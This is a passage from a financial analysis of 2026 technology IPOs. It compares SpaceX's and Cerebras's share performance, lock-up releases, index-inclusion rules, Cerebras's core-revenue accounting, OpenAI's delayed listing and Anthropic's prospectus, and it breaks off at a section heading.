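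The Information linked the slide in July to the approaching release, although chip and other AI shares were also falling sharply that month. KIRO 7's *SpaceX shares rise even as company insiders get a chance to sell* (2026) reported that more than 900 million shares became available to trade on 6 August. They were worth about $104 billion at that day's close, more than SpaceX had raised in its IPO. The price still rose 6.1%, probably because investors who expected heavy selling had already sold. Within a week the shares were back above $135.

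SpaceX's second-quarter revenue rose 92% to $7.81 billion, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026), but the closing prices imply that its shares fell about 14% the day after the report. Third-quarter revenue rose 161% to $14.6 billion, and the company made a net profit of $4.4 billion. Its capital spending that quarter exceeded its revenue by $5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026).

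SpaceX's shares fell 17.8% in the month to 5 November, which *SPCX Sinks 17.8% as Spacex Stock Faces Spending Surge* (Morgan, 2026) linked to the company's spending plans. The lock-up schedule may also have contributed, because it let insiders sell another 42% of their eligible holdings during those weeks. The price fell another 2.2% between 10 and 12 November. Most of the remaining restrictions on insider sales end around 8 December.

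### What changed after the Cerebras debut

SpaceX had settled most of its plans before Cerebras sold a share.

| | Reported before 14 May | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Money to be raised | $75 billion | $75 billion, plus the over-allotment |
| Valuation | $1.75 trillion or more | $1.77 trillion |
| Banks | At least 21, led by five | 22 named at closing, with the same five leading |
| Exchange | Nasdaq preferred | Nasdaq |
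| Listing date | June | 12 June |
| Share for individual investors | Up to 30% | About 20% |

Reuters had described the group of banks by 31 March (Wang, 2026, *SpaceX lines up 21 banks for mega IPO, code-named project Apex*). The reported valuation target jumped to more than $2 trillion just after Cerebras's debut, but this may only reflect different sources, because Reuters still gave roughly $1.75 trillion the same day. SpaceX's final valuation was almost the same as the April target, and individual investors received a smaller part of the offering than the company had planned.

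If Cerebras's debut affected SpaceX's offering, it most likely affected the listing date. On 15 May, Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX accelerates IPO timeline, targets June 12 listing on Nasdaq, sources say* (2026) reported that SpaceX had moved its target date from late June to 12 June. Reuters' sources attributed the change partly to the SEC reviewing the paperwork faster than expected. Because that explanation is only partial, Cerebras's debut could also have contributed, and the timing is suggestive.

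Cerebras's first day of trading is unlikely to be that other reason. By 15 May SpaceX had dates for its prospectus, roadshow and sale, and its April plan had already put the roadshow in the week of 8 June. If Cerebras influenced the decision, Cerebras's roadshow is a more likely cause than its first-day jump, because SpaceX could have seen Cerebras's price range rise on 11 May.

SpaceX could also have learned privately how investors responded to Cerebras, since Morgan Stanley and Barclays worked on both offerings and would have known. Davis Polk also advised the banks on both, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gibson Dunn, Davis Polk Grab Roles in SpaceX’s Largest-Ever IPO* (2026). In public, though, the people involved compared SpaceX with other companies. ION Analytics' sources discussed Facebook's order book and the two-week roadshows of Uber and Airbnb. Neither they nor the investors Lipschultz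 interviewed on the first day cited Cerebras.

The evidence therefore suggests that Cerebras's debut had at most a small effect on SpaceX's offering. SpaceX would almost certainly have sold $75 billion of shares in June even if Cerebras had stayed private, although a failed Cerebras offering might have led SpaceX's investors to bargain harder.

### Buyers who follow an index

Some demand for SpaceX shares came from funds tied to stock indexes, regardless of investors' mood. Many funds hold whatever is in a particular index, and others are judged against one and hesitate to leave out a large member. One banker told ION Analytics that professional investors would feel they had to own SpaceX "because what if it works?"

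A Nasdaq rule change brought this demand forward. On 30 March Nasdaq announced that very large new listings could join the Nasdaq-100, an index of big companies on its exchange, after 15 trading days instead of at least three months, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX, Big IPOs Are Set to Gain Fast Entry to Nasdaq 100* (2026). The rule covers companies that would rank among the index's 40 largest. The exchange operator CME Group said the old rules also required a float of at least 10%. SpaceX started with 4.9%, so under those rules it would have had to wait for insiders' shares to become tradable.

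Quartz (2026) reported that SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100 on 7 July with a weight that JPMorgan estimated at about 1.3%. At that weight, funds that copy the index must hold about $1.3 billion of SpaceX shares for every $100 billion they manage, whatever their managers think of the price. Other investors could buy in June to sell to those funds in July, which may have briefly raised the share price and contributed to its early peak.

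Reuters wrote in May that S&P Dow Jones Indices had introduced similar fast-entry rules. These rules did not apply to the S&P 500, which many more funds follow. Quartz reported that the S&P 500's owner had kept the index's existing criteria, including a year of trading and four consecutive profitable quarters, so SpaceX could not yet join.

The Nasdaq rule makes SpaceX's offering a weaker test of enthusiasm for AI. Cerebras, at $67 billion, was too small to benefit from the rule in the same way. The rule predates the Cerebras roadshow by five weeks, so it cannot be a response to Cerebras's success.

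### Whether SpaceX crowded out smaller companies

Art Hogan of B. Riley Wealth spoke of "a finite amount of investment dollars" in June and told ION Analytics that the giant listings should be spaced apart. The amounts involved made his concern plausible, as BlackRock, the asset manager, had discussed buying $5 billion to $10 billion of SpaceX shares.

One investor also said that nobody would look seriously at other offerings before 4 July because "SpaceX is all that matters". Several bankers expected a successful SpaceX IPO to open the summer market to companies of all sizes, but thought a poor one might close it until September.

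In the second quarter, 48 IPOs raised $104.8 billion, according to Renaissance Capital's *The 2Q26 IPO Market's Law Firm Leaderboard* (2026). SpaceX and Cerebras raised $80.6 billion of that. The table compares the other 46 IPOs with Renaissance Capital's figures for earlier quarters.

| Quarter | IPOs | Money raised | Without SpaceX and Cerebras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 44 | $7.0 billion | $7.0 billion |
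| Third quarter of 2025 | 64 | $15.3 billion | $15.3 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 41 | $13.2 billion | $13.2 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | 34 | $9.9 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 48 | $104.8 billion | $24.2 billion |

The other companies raised about three and a half times as much as all companies had a year earlier, and more than in any quarter since at least the start of 2023. But part of that money came in April and early May, so the quarterly total could hide a squeeze in June.

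According to Renaissance, US IPOs had raised about $28 billion in 2026 by the end of the week in which Cerebras listed, and $114.7 billion by the end of June, including SpaceX's $75 billion. Other companies therefore raised roughly $12 billion in the six weeks around SpaceX's offering, more than the whole market had raised in the first three months of the year. One of them was Liftoff, which successfully returned to the market in early June.

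Renaissance Capital (2026) observed on 2 June that early June was packed with offerings, while more issuers were waiting until SpaceX had finished. This is evidence that some companies rescheduled their offerings to avoid SpaceX's, which does them little harm if the market is still healthy a month later.

Matthew Kennedy, a strategist at Renaissance, said in ION Analytics' *US IPO market eyes post-Labor Day window with optimism, lessons learned* that July 2026 "took so much of the wind out of the sails". The Philadelphia semiconductor index fell by nearly 20% over the month. On 29 July the South Korean memory chip maker SK Hynix reported a record profit that was below forecasts, and its shares dropped as much as 19%. The sandwich chain Jersey Mike's and the fashion brand Reformation had soft debuts late in the month, which ION Analytics blamed on their ambitious valuations and nervous buyers.

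SpaceX may have contributed to that nervousness, since its shares had lost about half their peak value. But a shortage of cash does not explain the July slump well, because investors had paid most of the money for SpaceX in June, when other companies were raising plenty. The slump began with doubts about AI spending, which could hurt a company with no connection to AI even if no giant was selling shares. It also contradicted the bankers' theory that a good SpaceX debut would ensure a good summer for other offerings.

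### Third-quarter totals and the autumn

By 8 September, US IPOs had raised a record $146 billion in 2026, or $71 billion without SpaceX, according to Renaissance Capital's *Fall 2026 US IPO Preview* (2026). The total without SpaceX was 61% higher than the total for all of 2025. Subtracting the amount raised in the first half of the year leaves about $31 billion for the ten weeks from the start of July, twice what companies raised in the whole third quarter of 2025.

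This is hard to reconcile with Kennedy's description of July, but one company could account for the difference. SK Hynix announced a Nasdaq listing in July that aimed to raise $26.5 billion, according to *Anthropic lists with a bang, then market blinks* (Mawson, 2026). If Renaissance counted it, all other companies raised only about $5 billion in those ten weeks, which would be a severe slowdown. Mawson still described the listing as planned in November, which suggests it was not in the September total. The $31 billion is therefore poor evidence that smaller companies had recovered.

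Counts of companies are also mixed. Stout recorded 186 US listings in the first half of 2026, up 12% from a year earlier, while Renaissance's quarterly counts add up to 82, down from 97. Stout's count probably includes blank-cheque companies, which Renaissance leaves out. But the whole decline in Renaissance's count came in the first quarter, before any giant had listed, and its second-quarter count was slightly higher than a year earlier.

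Investors favoured companies linked to AI in May. By the end of the month, May's IPOs were trading an average of 5% above their offer prices, and only about half were above them. Cerebras, Fervo and the Blackstone data centre trust all had solid gains. Fervo had risen more than 50% by the end of its first week, and a gain of that size would account for nearly four of the five percentage points. The other companies would then account for little more than one point, as Lessin's view of the market would predict.

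The pattern was less clear in July, when Bending Spoons, an Italian company that buys and runs apps, rose 43% on its debut, according to *Q3 2026 IPO Market Opens at Record Pace* (2026). It was profitable, and its quarterly revenue had more than doubled to $601.3 million. Kennedy called it "a data point for the software industry" but warned that it had little in common with most software companies waiting to list. Ilir Mujalovic of the law firm Cleary Gottlieb told ION Analytics in August that the IPO window was "generally open, but not for all industries".

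Several companies outside AI had still not listed. Encore, an events business that Blackstone owns, published its prospectus on 10 April but had not sold shares five months later. Renaissance expected Canva, one of the companies that The Next Web had worried about in May, to list in 2027. Either may have been waiting for the largest offerings to finish, but Encore might equally have disliked the price on offer, and Canva had not announced a listing date, so it may not have delayed at all.

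In May, investors had feared that giant offerings would leave too little money for smaller companies. On 21 October, in *Is Anthropic the IPO market's last hope for 2026?*, Chittum (2026) reported more bad news for new listings and suggested that a giant offering might revive the market.

### The companies that filed after Cerebras

Heitzmann had expected the debut to bring other companies to market. Renaissance counted 29 new public filings in May, the highest monthly total of 2026 up to that point. Most of those companies must have started work before Cerebras listed, since even SpaceX, which had an unusually fast review, took seven weeks to go from its confidential filing to its public one. Filings prompted by the debut should have appeared later, but total filings fell to 21 in June, then were 22 in July and 16 in August. These counts exclude confidential filings.

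Most of the AI companies that filed to go public planned to supply electricity and buildings. Jamie Turturici of Barclays said in May that chip companies were racing to list, but the prominent AI-linked filers that Renaissance named in September were in power and construction.

| Company | Public filing | Business | Expected size of offering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtec Nuclear | 10 July | Nuclear equipment | $2 billion |
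| CoVolt Power | 21 August | Construction for power projects | $200 million |
| Aggreko | 24 August | Rented power equipment | $1.5 billion |
| SB Energy | 1 September | Power and data centres | $5 billion |

ION Analytics reported that the data centre companies Switch, Nscale and DayOne had also filed confidentially by August. All of these companies had reasons to raise money regardless of Cerebras, because data centres were being built faster than existing owners could pay for them.

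SB Energy, backed by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, resembled Cerebras most closely. OpenAI and Nvidia were each both a customer and an investor. The company had revenue of $213 million in 2025 but a backlog of almost half a trillion dollars, and it was reportedly seeking a valuation of $50 billion. That would be about 235 times its 2025 revenue, three times the multiple at which Cerebras had sold its shares.

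## Cerebras shares after the debut, May to December 2026

Cerebras shares fell about 10% on 15 May, their second day of trading. By early November they traded at about half the offer price and less than a quarter of their first-day peak. Yet the company had raised its sales forecast for the year in August and was about to raise it again. The table shows the returns for people who paid the offer price, the first day's closing price and the price of the first trade.

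| Date | Share price | Paid $185 | Paid $311.07 | Paid $350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May, close | about $280 | +51% | −10% | −20% |
| 22 June, close | $224.43 | +21% | −28% | −36% |
| 6 November, close | about $90 | −51% | −71% | −74% |
| 11 November, close | about $102 | −45% | −67% | −71% |
| 12 November, close | about $98 | −47% | −69% | −72% |
| 30 November, close | about $100 | −46% | −68% | −72% |
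| 1 December, 10:40 a.m. | $126.11 | −32% | −59% | −64% |

The June price comes from MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes market news. The November prices are approximate, calculated from percentages in Reuters' *Cerebras shares surge as profit surprise, forecast raise ease AI spending worries* (2026), EconoTimes' *Cerebras Stock Adds 12.7% but Remains About 45% Below IPO Price* (2026) and Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026).

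Investors who bought shares from the banks at the offer price could sell at a profit until late June. At the 1 December price, the shares would have to rise 47% to return to the offer price and 178% to return to the price of the first trade. The last private investors, who paid $89.02 a share early in 2026, had almost no gain left at the November low, while those who paid $36.23 in the autumn of 2025 still had about two and a half times their money.

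### The margin warning in June

The shares lost more than a quarter of their first-day closing value before Cerebras published any results. Kansal (2026), in *Cloud growth to power two-thirds of Cerebras revenue in 2026*, put them 31% below their high by 18 June, despite continued enthusiasm for AI infrastructure spending. They were also unusually volatile: according to MEXC, they moved more than 3% in most of their first 25 sessions, and option prices implied a move of up to 13% in the week of the first results.

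On 23 June, Cerebras (2026) reported first-quarter revenue of $193.4 million, up 94% from a year earlier, and forecast $855 million to $865 million for the whole year. Analysts had expected about $182 million and $828 million. The shares still fell more than 9% after hours, which Stocktwits' *CBRS Stock Tumbles 9% After-Hours Following Mixed First-Quarter Print and Margin Warning* attributed to disappointing earnings and lower expected margins. Late in the next day's session, the fall reached 19%, taking the shares below $185, according to Eastmoney's news flash *Cerebras跌幅扩大至19% 跌破IPO发行价* (2026).

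The earnings may have seemed disappointing because two different measures were compared. Analysts expected an adjusted loss of 16 cents a share, while Cerebras reported a loss of 22 cents under standard accounting rules. Its own adjusted loss was $2.5 million, or about 4 cents a share.

The margin warning was more serious. Cerebras's adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products and services, was 47% in the first quarter, and the company forecast 36% to 38% for the second. It also expected second-quarter adjusted revenue of about $194 million, barely above the first quarter's $191.3 million, which left more than half of the year's sales to come after June.

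Cerebras had already warned in its prospectus of lower margins as it added cloud capacity. After the June results, Glancy Law, a firm that brings claims for shareholders, invited investors who had lost money to contact it. The shares reportedly regained some of their losses in July, even though chip shares in general fell sharply.

### Core revenue and the warrant charges

Cerebras asks investors to judge it by "core" revenue, which differs from revenue under US accounting rules in two main ways. One is the treatment of warrants that Cerebras gives to customers such as OpenAI. If a customer buys $100 of computing and earns Cerebras shares worth $20 by doing so, accounting rules treat the shares as a discount. Cerebras then reports $80 of revenue under those rules and $100 of core revenue.

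The other difference has the opposite effect. Cerebras pays some data-centre costs for particular customers, who reimburse it. It includes the reimbursements in reported revenue but leaves them out of core revenue because it makes almost no profit on them.

| 2026, in millions | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported revenue | $193.4 | $180.1 | $210.8 |
| Plus warrant charges | $2.1 | $44.3 | $36.4 |
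| Minus reimbursed costs | $4.1 | $14.5 | about $16.3 |
| Core revenue | $191.3 | $209.9 | $230.9 |

Whether revenue rose or fell between the first and second quarters depends on the measure. Reported revenue fell 7%, while core revenue rose 10%.

Cerebras argues that the warrant charges involve no cash and depend on how it values the shares, so investors can learn little from them about prices or sales volumes. That is a reasonable argument for using core revenue to measure how much computing it sells. But shareholders own a smaller part of the company each time a customer exercises warrants. The charges will also continue, because at the end of June Cerebras (2026) reported $1.13 billion of customer warrants on its balance sheet that it had yet to deduct from revenue, up from $152 million six months earlier.

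Warrant charges also account for much of the difference between the two gross margins. In the second quarter, the reported margin was 14% and the core margin was 41%. Adding back only the warrant charges would raise the reported margin to 31%. Most of the remaining gap came from employees' stock awards and reimbursed costs.

Accounting explains only part of the decline. The core margin on cloud and other services fell from 53% to 42% in one quarter, as the company had warned when it described the cost of expanding.

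Stock awards had a much larger effect on net income. Cerebras lost $450.5 million in the second quarter, after recording $377 million in stock-based pay. That expense was under $10 million in the first quarter and probably jumped because the IPO triggered awards employees had accumulated over several years.

### From the August results to the November low

On 12 August Cerebras reported second-quarter results that beat its own forecasts. Core revenue was $16 million above forecast, and core gross margin was several percentage points above. The company raised its full-year forecast to between $880 million and $890 million and said it planned to more than triple revenue in 2027. SiliconANGLE reported that the shares plunged anyway.

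The midpoint of the new forecast was $25 million higher than in June, but $16 million of that had already arrived in the second quarter, so Cerebras had raised its expectations for the rest of the year by only about $9 million. It also forecast just 2% growth in core revenue from the second quarter to the third, which meant that investors who were paying for very fast growth would have to wait at least another quarter to see it. Cerebras expected a core operating loss of 23% to 25% of revenue in the third quarter, up from 16%.

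The shares were reportedly still at $166.43 in early October. By 6 November they had fallen by almost half, to roughly $90.

A report in October that a fast OpenAI service ran on Nvidia chips gave investors a reason to worry about Cerebras in particular, because speed was the company's main selling point. In August, Cerebras had announced that it was running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model at 750 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. Using Nvidia chips for one service would not cancel the capacity OpenAI had already ordered from Cerebras, but if those chips were fast enough, OpenAI would have less reason to exercise its option for more.

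### The third-quarter results and new customers

Cerebras published its third-quarter results on 12 November, and reports disagreed about whether its revenue had beaten expectations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) described a narrow miss, comparing reported revenue of $210.8 million with analysts' average forecast of $214.7 million. Wheatley's *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (2026) described a comfortable beat, comparing core revenue of $230.9 million with the same forecast. The second comparison is probably right, because the forecast falls within the range of $214 million to $216 million that Cerebras had predicted for core revenue in August.

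Core revenue rose 70% from a year earlier, entirely because of the cloud business. Reported revenue from cloud and other services more than tripled to $141.9 million, while hardware revenue fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million. The reported gross margin was 20%, below the 35.7% analysts expected, according to Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026).

Reuters described the adjusted profit of $29.8 million as a surprise, since analysts had expected a loss of $38.4 million. The profit probably came from the IPO money rather than from selling computers, because Wheatley reported an adjusted operating margin of −14%, or an operating loss of about $32 million. About $62 million must therefore have come from outside the company's operations, most likely as interest on its cash. Cerebras had held $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The operating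 loss was still much smaller than the company had forecast.

Investors had more reason to welcome the new sales forecast. Cerebras raised its 2026 forecast to between $940 million and $960 million, above the roughly $887 million analysts expected. It forecast fourth-quarter sales of $310 million to $330 million, at least a third more than in the previous quarter.

Andrew Feldman, the chief executive, said deliveries to OpenAI were late because the whole industry was short of land and power, not because Cerebras had trouble making chips. The company had secured 700 megawatts of data-centre capacity for delivery by the end of 2027, less than the 750 megawatts OpenAI alone had ordered for delivery by 2028, and it had other cloud customers to serve. Cerebras could also lose sales, because late delivery gives OpenAI a right to cancel.

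Cerebras also announced a cloud agreement with Microsoft, with the first revenue expected in early 2027. It had recently made a similar agreement with Oracle, whose cloud customers should be able to use Cerebras machines in 2027. These agreements could reduce its dependence on OpenAI and the two Abu Dhabi customers, but the company gave few details of the size of the deals.

Wheatley noted that the backlog had grown only slightly, from $25.4 billion to about $26 billion, and said this did little to settle concerns that the new deals were small. However, the backlog is weak evidence about the size of the Microsoft deal, because Feldman said the companies had signed it about a month before the results, which would be after the quarter ended on 30 September.

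Cerebras shares rose about 17% during trading on 13 November. InTickers' *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS) Stock Analysis*, dated two days later, lists a price of $108.72, which suggests that they ended the day up about 11%. By 30 November, after investors had become able to buy shares in Anthropic, a much larger AI company, Cerebras shares had lost nearly all of that gain.

### Nvidia becomes a partner

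On 1 December Cerebras and Nvidia announced that they would combine their machines for inference. Nvidia's chips will process a user's prompt, which requires a lot of calculation, and Cerebras's chips will generate the answer, where their fast memory helps most. Cerebras was already developing similar systems with AMD and Amazon.

The shares rose sharply, though reports during the day differed on the size of the gain. Inquisitr cited CNBC for a 19% rise, Barron's for 25% and GuruFocus for almost 27%. GuruFocus reported a price of $126.11 at 10:40 a.m., while a 19% rise would put it at about $118.

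Tom O'Malley, an analyst at Barclays, said the partnership further disproved the idea that Cerebras's product had "some technology flaw". Barclays had helped sell the company's shares in May, but Nvidia's participation supports his view, because Nvidia had little reason to promote a competitor's chip that did not work. The companies disclosed no financial terms, so the effect on Cerebras's revenue is unclear. Customers may also see Cerebras's machines as an addition to Nvidia's rather than a replacement, which would leave Cerebras with a smaller part of each sale.

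GuruFocus estimated that the company was worth 32 times its forecast 2026 revenue after the jump. At the first day's closing value of $67 billion, it would have been worth about 71 times the same forecast.

### The lock-up releases

As Cerebras reported these results, the number of shares available to trade was growing quickly. Cerebras' *Investor FAQs* confirms that the company released insiders' shares in batches before the standard 180-day lock-up ended. Counted from the final prospectus, that lock-up ended on 9 November. The table combines the release schedule in that prospectus with the 226.5 million shares outstanding on 17 June (Cerebras, 2026).

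| Period | Shares newly available | Total available | Part of all issued shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 15 May | 34.5 million from the IPO and up to 5 million from employees | up to 39.5 million | 17% |
| After the first-quarter results, from late June | 28 million to 30 million | about 69 million | 30% |
| After the second-quarter results, from mid-August | about 36 million | about 105 million | 46% |
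| Every two weeks from 19 August to 28 October, and the rest by November | up to 122 million | up to 226.5 million | up to 100% |

These are the most shares that owners could sell, and many will have kept theirs.

A growing float can lower a share price even if nothing changes at the company. Suppose investors would hold 40 million Cerebras shares at $300 and 100 million at $200. If only 40 million shares can be traded, the most enthusiastic buyers can hold them all at $300. If insiders then want to sell another 60 million, the price has to fall to $200 to attract enough buyers, even if the first group is as enthusiastic as before.

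In theory the price should fall before the shares are released, because the schedule is public. Investors who already own shares can sell early, and others can sell short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. But shares are hard to borrow when few are available, so part of the fall may not come until the release.

The June and August falls are hard to attribute to the lock-up, because Cerebras released shares from it just after publishing results. November is a better test because the 180-day lock-up ended before the company published its third-quarter results. The shares were at or near their lowest price on Friday 6 November, the last trading day before the lock-up ended, and had risen 12.7% by the following Wednesday, when the results were still unpublished. SpaceX's shares also rose when a large batch of insiders' stock became tradable in August.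 In both cases investors may have sold in advance and bought back afterwards, although some Cerebras buyers may have been expecting good results.

### Company trouble or a falling sector

The broad stock market does not explain the decline. Alongside its article on the third-quarter results, 24/7 Wall St. showed the S&P 500 at 7,606.60, 1.4% above its close on the day Cerebras debuted. The Dow was up 4.6% over the same period. The site also showed the Nasdaq-100, a technology-heavy index of large Nasdaq companies, down only 0.07% for the day, so there was no sign of a general technology sell-off in that session.

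Chip shares did much worse. They slumped in July and fell again in the autumn, and by 11 November Nvidia was 29% below its October peak. The same percentage fall from Cerebras's reported early October price of $166.43 would have taken it to about $118, but its actual price was about $102. On that rough comparison, a fall matching Nvidia's would make up about three-quarters of Cerebras's decline between those dates.

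Nvidia is an imperfect measure of the sector because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in the week of the Cerebras results. EconoTimes contrasted Nvidia's 6.9% fall from 6 to 11 November with Cerebras's 12.7% rise, but the bad news about Nvidia could have helped Cerebras, its competitor.

Sector-wide moves explain less of the decline before October. By 22 June the shares had fallen 28% from their first-day close, although investors were still keen on AI infrastructure and the company had not yet reported any results. The best explanation is that the debut price was too high, probably because the float was small. The shares fell on 24 June in response to the company's own forecasts. They lost another 26% between 22 June and early October, a period that included the July slump and the August results.

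Cerebras's business stayed close to what it had told investors to expect. Its prospectus predicted about $3.7 billion of revenue from its backlog by the end of 2027. If Cerebras meets its latest forecast for 2026 and then triples revenue in 2027, its revenue for the two years will total about $3.8 billion. The two totals are not fully comparable, because the second includes new contracts and uses core revenue, but investors appear to have lowered the price they would pay for roughly the same expected sales.

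By December, the share price was close to Gil Luria's estimate of $115, which had looked extreme in May. His doubts about the chip's ability to run larger models now look weaker, because Cerebras has since run Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, at close to 1,000 tokens a second in a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis.

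## OpenAI's postponement and Anthropic's offering, June to December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had both sent confidential draft prospectuses to the SEC by 8 June, less than four weeks after the Cerebras debut. Anthropic completed the largest IPO on record in November. OpenAI postponed its IPO until 2027, and by December it was struggling to raise a much smaller sum from private investors.

### OpenAI's timetable

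Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially to go public. A week later, OpenAI said it had also filed but that "it may be a while" before it listed, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (2026) reported that some analysts thought the order could be decisive, because investors might not have the appetite for two major AI offerings at once.

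| Reported in | Expected listing | Valuation under discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | Undecided | $852 billion in the last completed round |
| Late June | Possibly 2027 | $1 trillion wanted in the IPO |
| August | 2027, or sooner | – |
| Mid-September | Not in 2026 | Private investors offered $1.2 trillion, OpenAI wanted $1.5 trillion |
| Early December | First half of 2027 | $1.25 trillion sought from private investors |

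The June report said that Sam Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, and in several banks fell on the news, according to Dina (2026), *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*. In August Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told staff that the company "will be a public company in 2027", or earlier if the business kept growing fast. She called the IPO "another fundraise" and told them not to worry if Anthropic listed first, according to a CNBC report cited in Dina (2026), *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*.

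Altman ruled out a 2026 offering on 12 September, telling Fortune that it was "an ill-advised moment to go public". Within days, newspapers reported that investors had approached OpenAI about a private round. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, wrote that $1.5 trillion would be roughly double the company's last valuation of $730 billion, set in March. The more familiar figure of $852 billion is for the same round and includes the $122 billion that investors put in.

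OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later cut this to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). By the start of December it had secured about $11 billion. The Financial Times reported that one financial adviser said none of their wealthy clients wanted to take part and existing investors had needed "lots of arm twisting" (cited in Faisal, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, 2026).

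Altman had already ruled out 2026, and the first half of 2027 fits what Friar told staff in August, although EconoTimes presented it as a new delay. The date is also a little earlier than the mid- to late 2027 that PitchBook's analysts had thought realistic in the spring. The news in December was that private investors, whose money was supposed to let OpenAI wait, had become reluctant too.

### Why OpenAI waited

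Paperwork probably did not prevent OpenAI from listing in 2026. Anthropic went from a confidential draft to its first trade in less than six months, and OpenAI had filed its own draft by 8 June, so a similar pace would have allowed a listing before the end of the year. OpenAI was less ready in other ways, because a company is harder to present to investors on a roadshow when senior managers have just left. Its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, left in August after less than a year in the job, and two other senior executives, Brad Lightcap and Fidji Simo, had already gone.

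Altman's target price does not fully explain the delay either. In June he was reportedly waiting for a $1 trillion valuation. By September private investors were offering to invest at $1.2 trillion, and he still would not list the company. He may have expected stock market investors to value it lower, or preferred to raise money without publishing OpenAI's accounts.

Those accounts were weaker than Anthropic's. The table combines later reports and Anthropic's prospectus with Wall Street Journal figures for the first half of the year, which 赵 relayed in *二季度收入仅增18%！OpenAI“暴雷”，远低于Anthropic*.

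| 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First-quarter revenue | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Second-quarter revenue | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Third-quarter revenue | about $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Third-quarter operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |

OpenAI's revenue grew only 18% in the second quarter, while Anthropic's more than doubled. That was the latest full quarter when Friar spoke to staff, and Wheatley (2026) described the contrast that same week in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*. In the third quarter, both companies' revenue grew by about 50%. In late October, after Anthropic had published its prospectus, Forlini (2026) still suggested in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* that OpenAI's consumer business and accelerating revenue might make a better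 financial story.

The acceleration did not last. OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what it had hoped for, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The Journal's sources blamed the disappointing reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was growing rapidly and that it saw new opportunities in cybersecurity.

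Slow growth therefore helps explain the caution in August and the trouble in December, but it explains September less well. OpenAI's losses are consistent with events throughout the period. In the third quarter it spent about $2.35 for every dollar of revenue, and it would have had to defend that spending publicly within a few weeks of Anthropic, which spent $1.03.

OpenAI also had enough money to wait, at least until the autumn. Friar said the $122 billion raised in March gave it flexibility, and a person familiar with the September talks told Bloomberg that new private money could postpone the listing by one or two quarters. But Amazon had made $35 billion of its investment conditional on an IPO or a technological milestone, so postponing the listing could delay that money.

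Earlier listings seem to have played only a small part in OpenAI's decision to postpone. CNBC reported in August that OpenAI's investors had watched SpaceX "trade unevenly". Cerebras shares first fell below their offer price on 24 June, five days before the report of a possible delay, but OpenAI had already warned on 8 June that its listing might take a while.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in late May at a valuation of $965 billion. Two days before the Cerebras debut, Bloomberg Law had reported talks about raising less than half that amount at a $900 billion valuation. Anthropic's revenue was more than doubling that quarter, which was enough reason for investors to put in more, though Cerebras's success might also have encouraged them.

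Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, reporting revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The revenue matches the total for the first two quarters of 2026. A week later the company added its third-quarter results, which are summarised in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

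Anthropic's third-quarter net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of those shares, and accounting rules required the company to record the increase as a loss. Cerebras had recorded a similar paper loss in 2024 on the shares it had promised to G42.

The operating loss was a much smaller $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals. Without a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

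Investors had some reasons for caution. Anthropic's quarterly growth had slowed from 144% to 47%, and price cuts and discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. The company had also committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, or 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Nearly a quarter of its revenue came from two customers, and many large customers had no long-term contract, according to Terrats (2026), in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*. It was still far less dependent on two buyers than Cerebras, which got 86% of its 2025 revenue from two related customers. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic had risen from about 950 to more than 11,900 in twelve months.

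New shareholders would also have little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board.

### From a $2 trillion target to $83 a share

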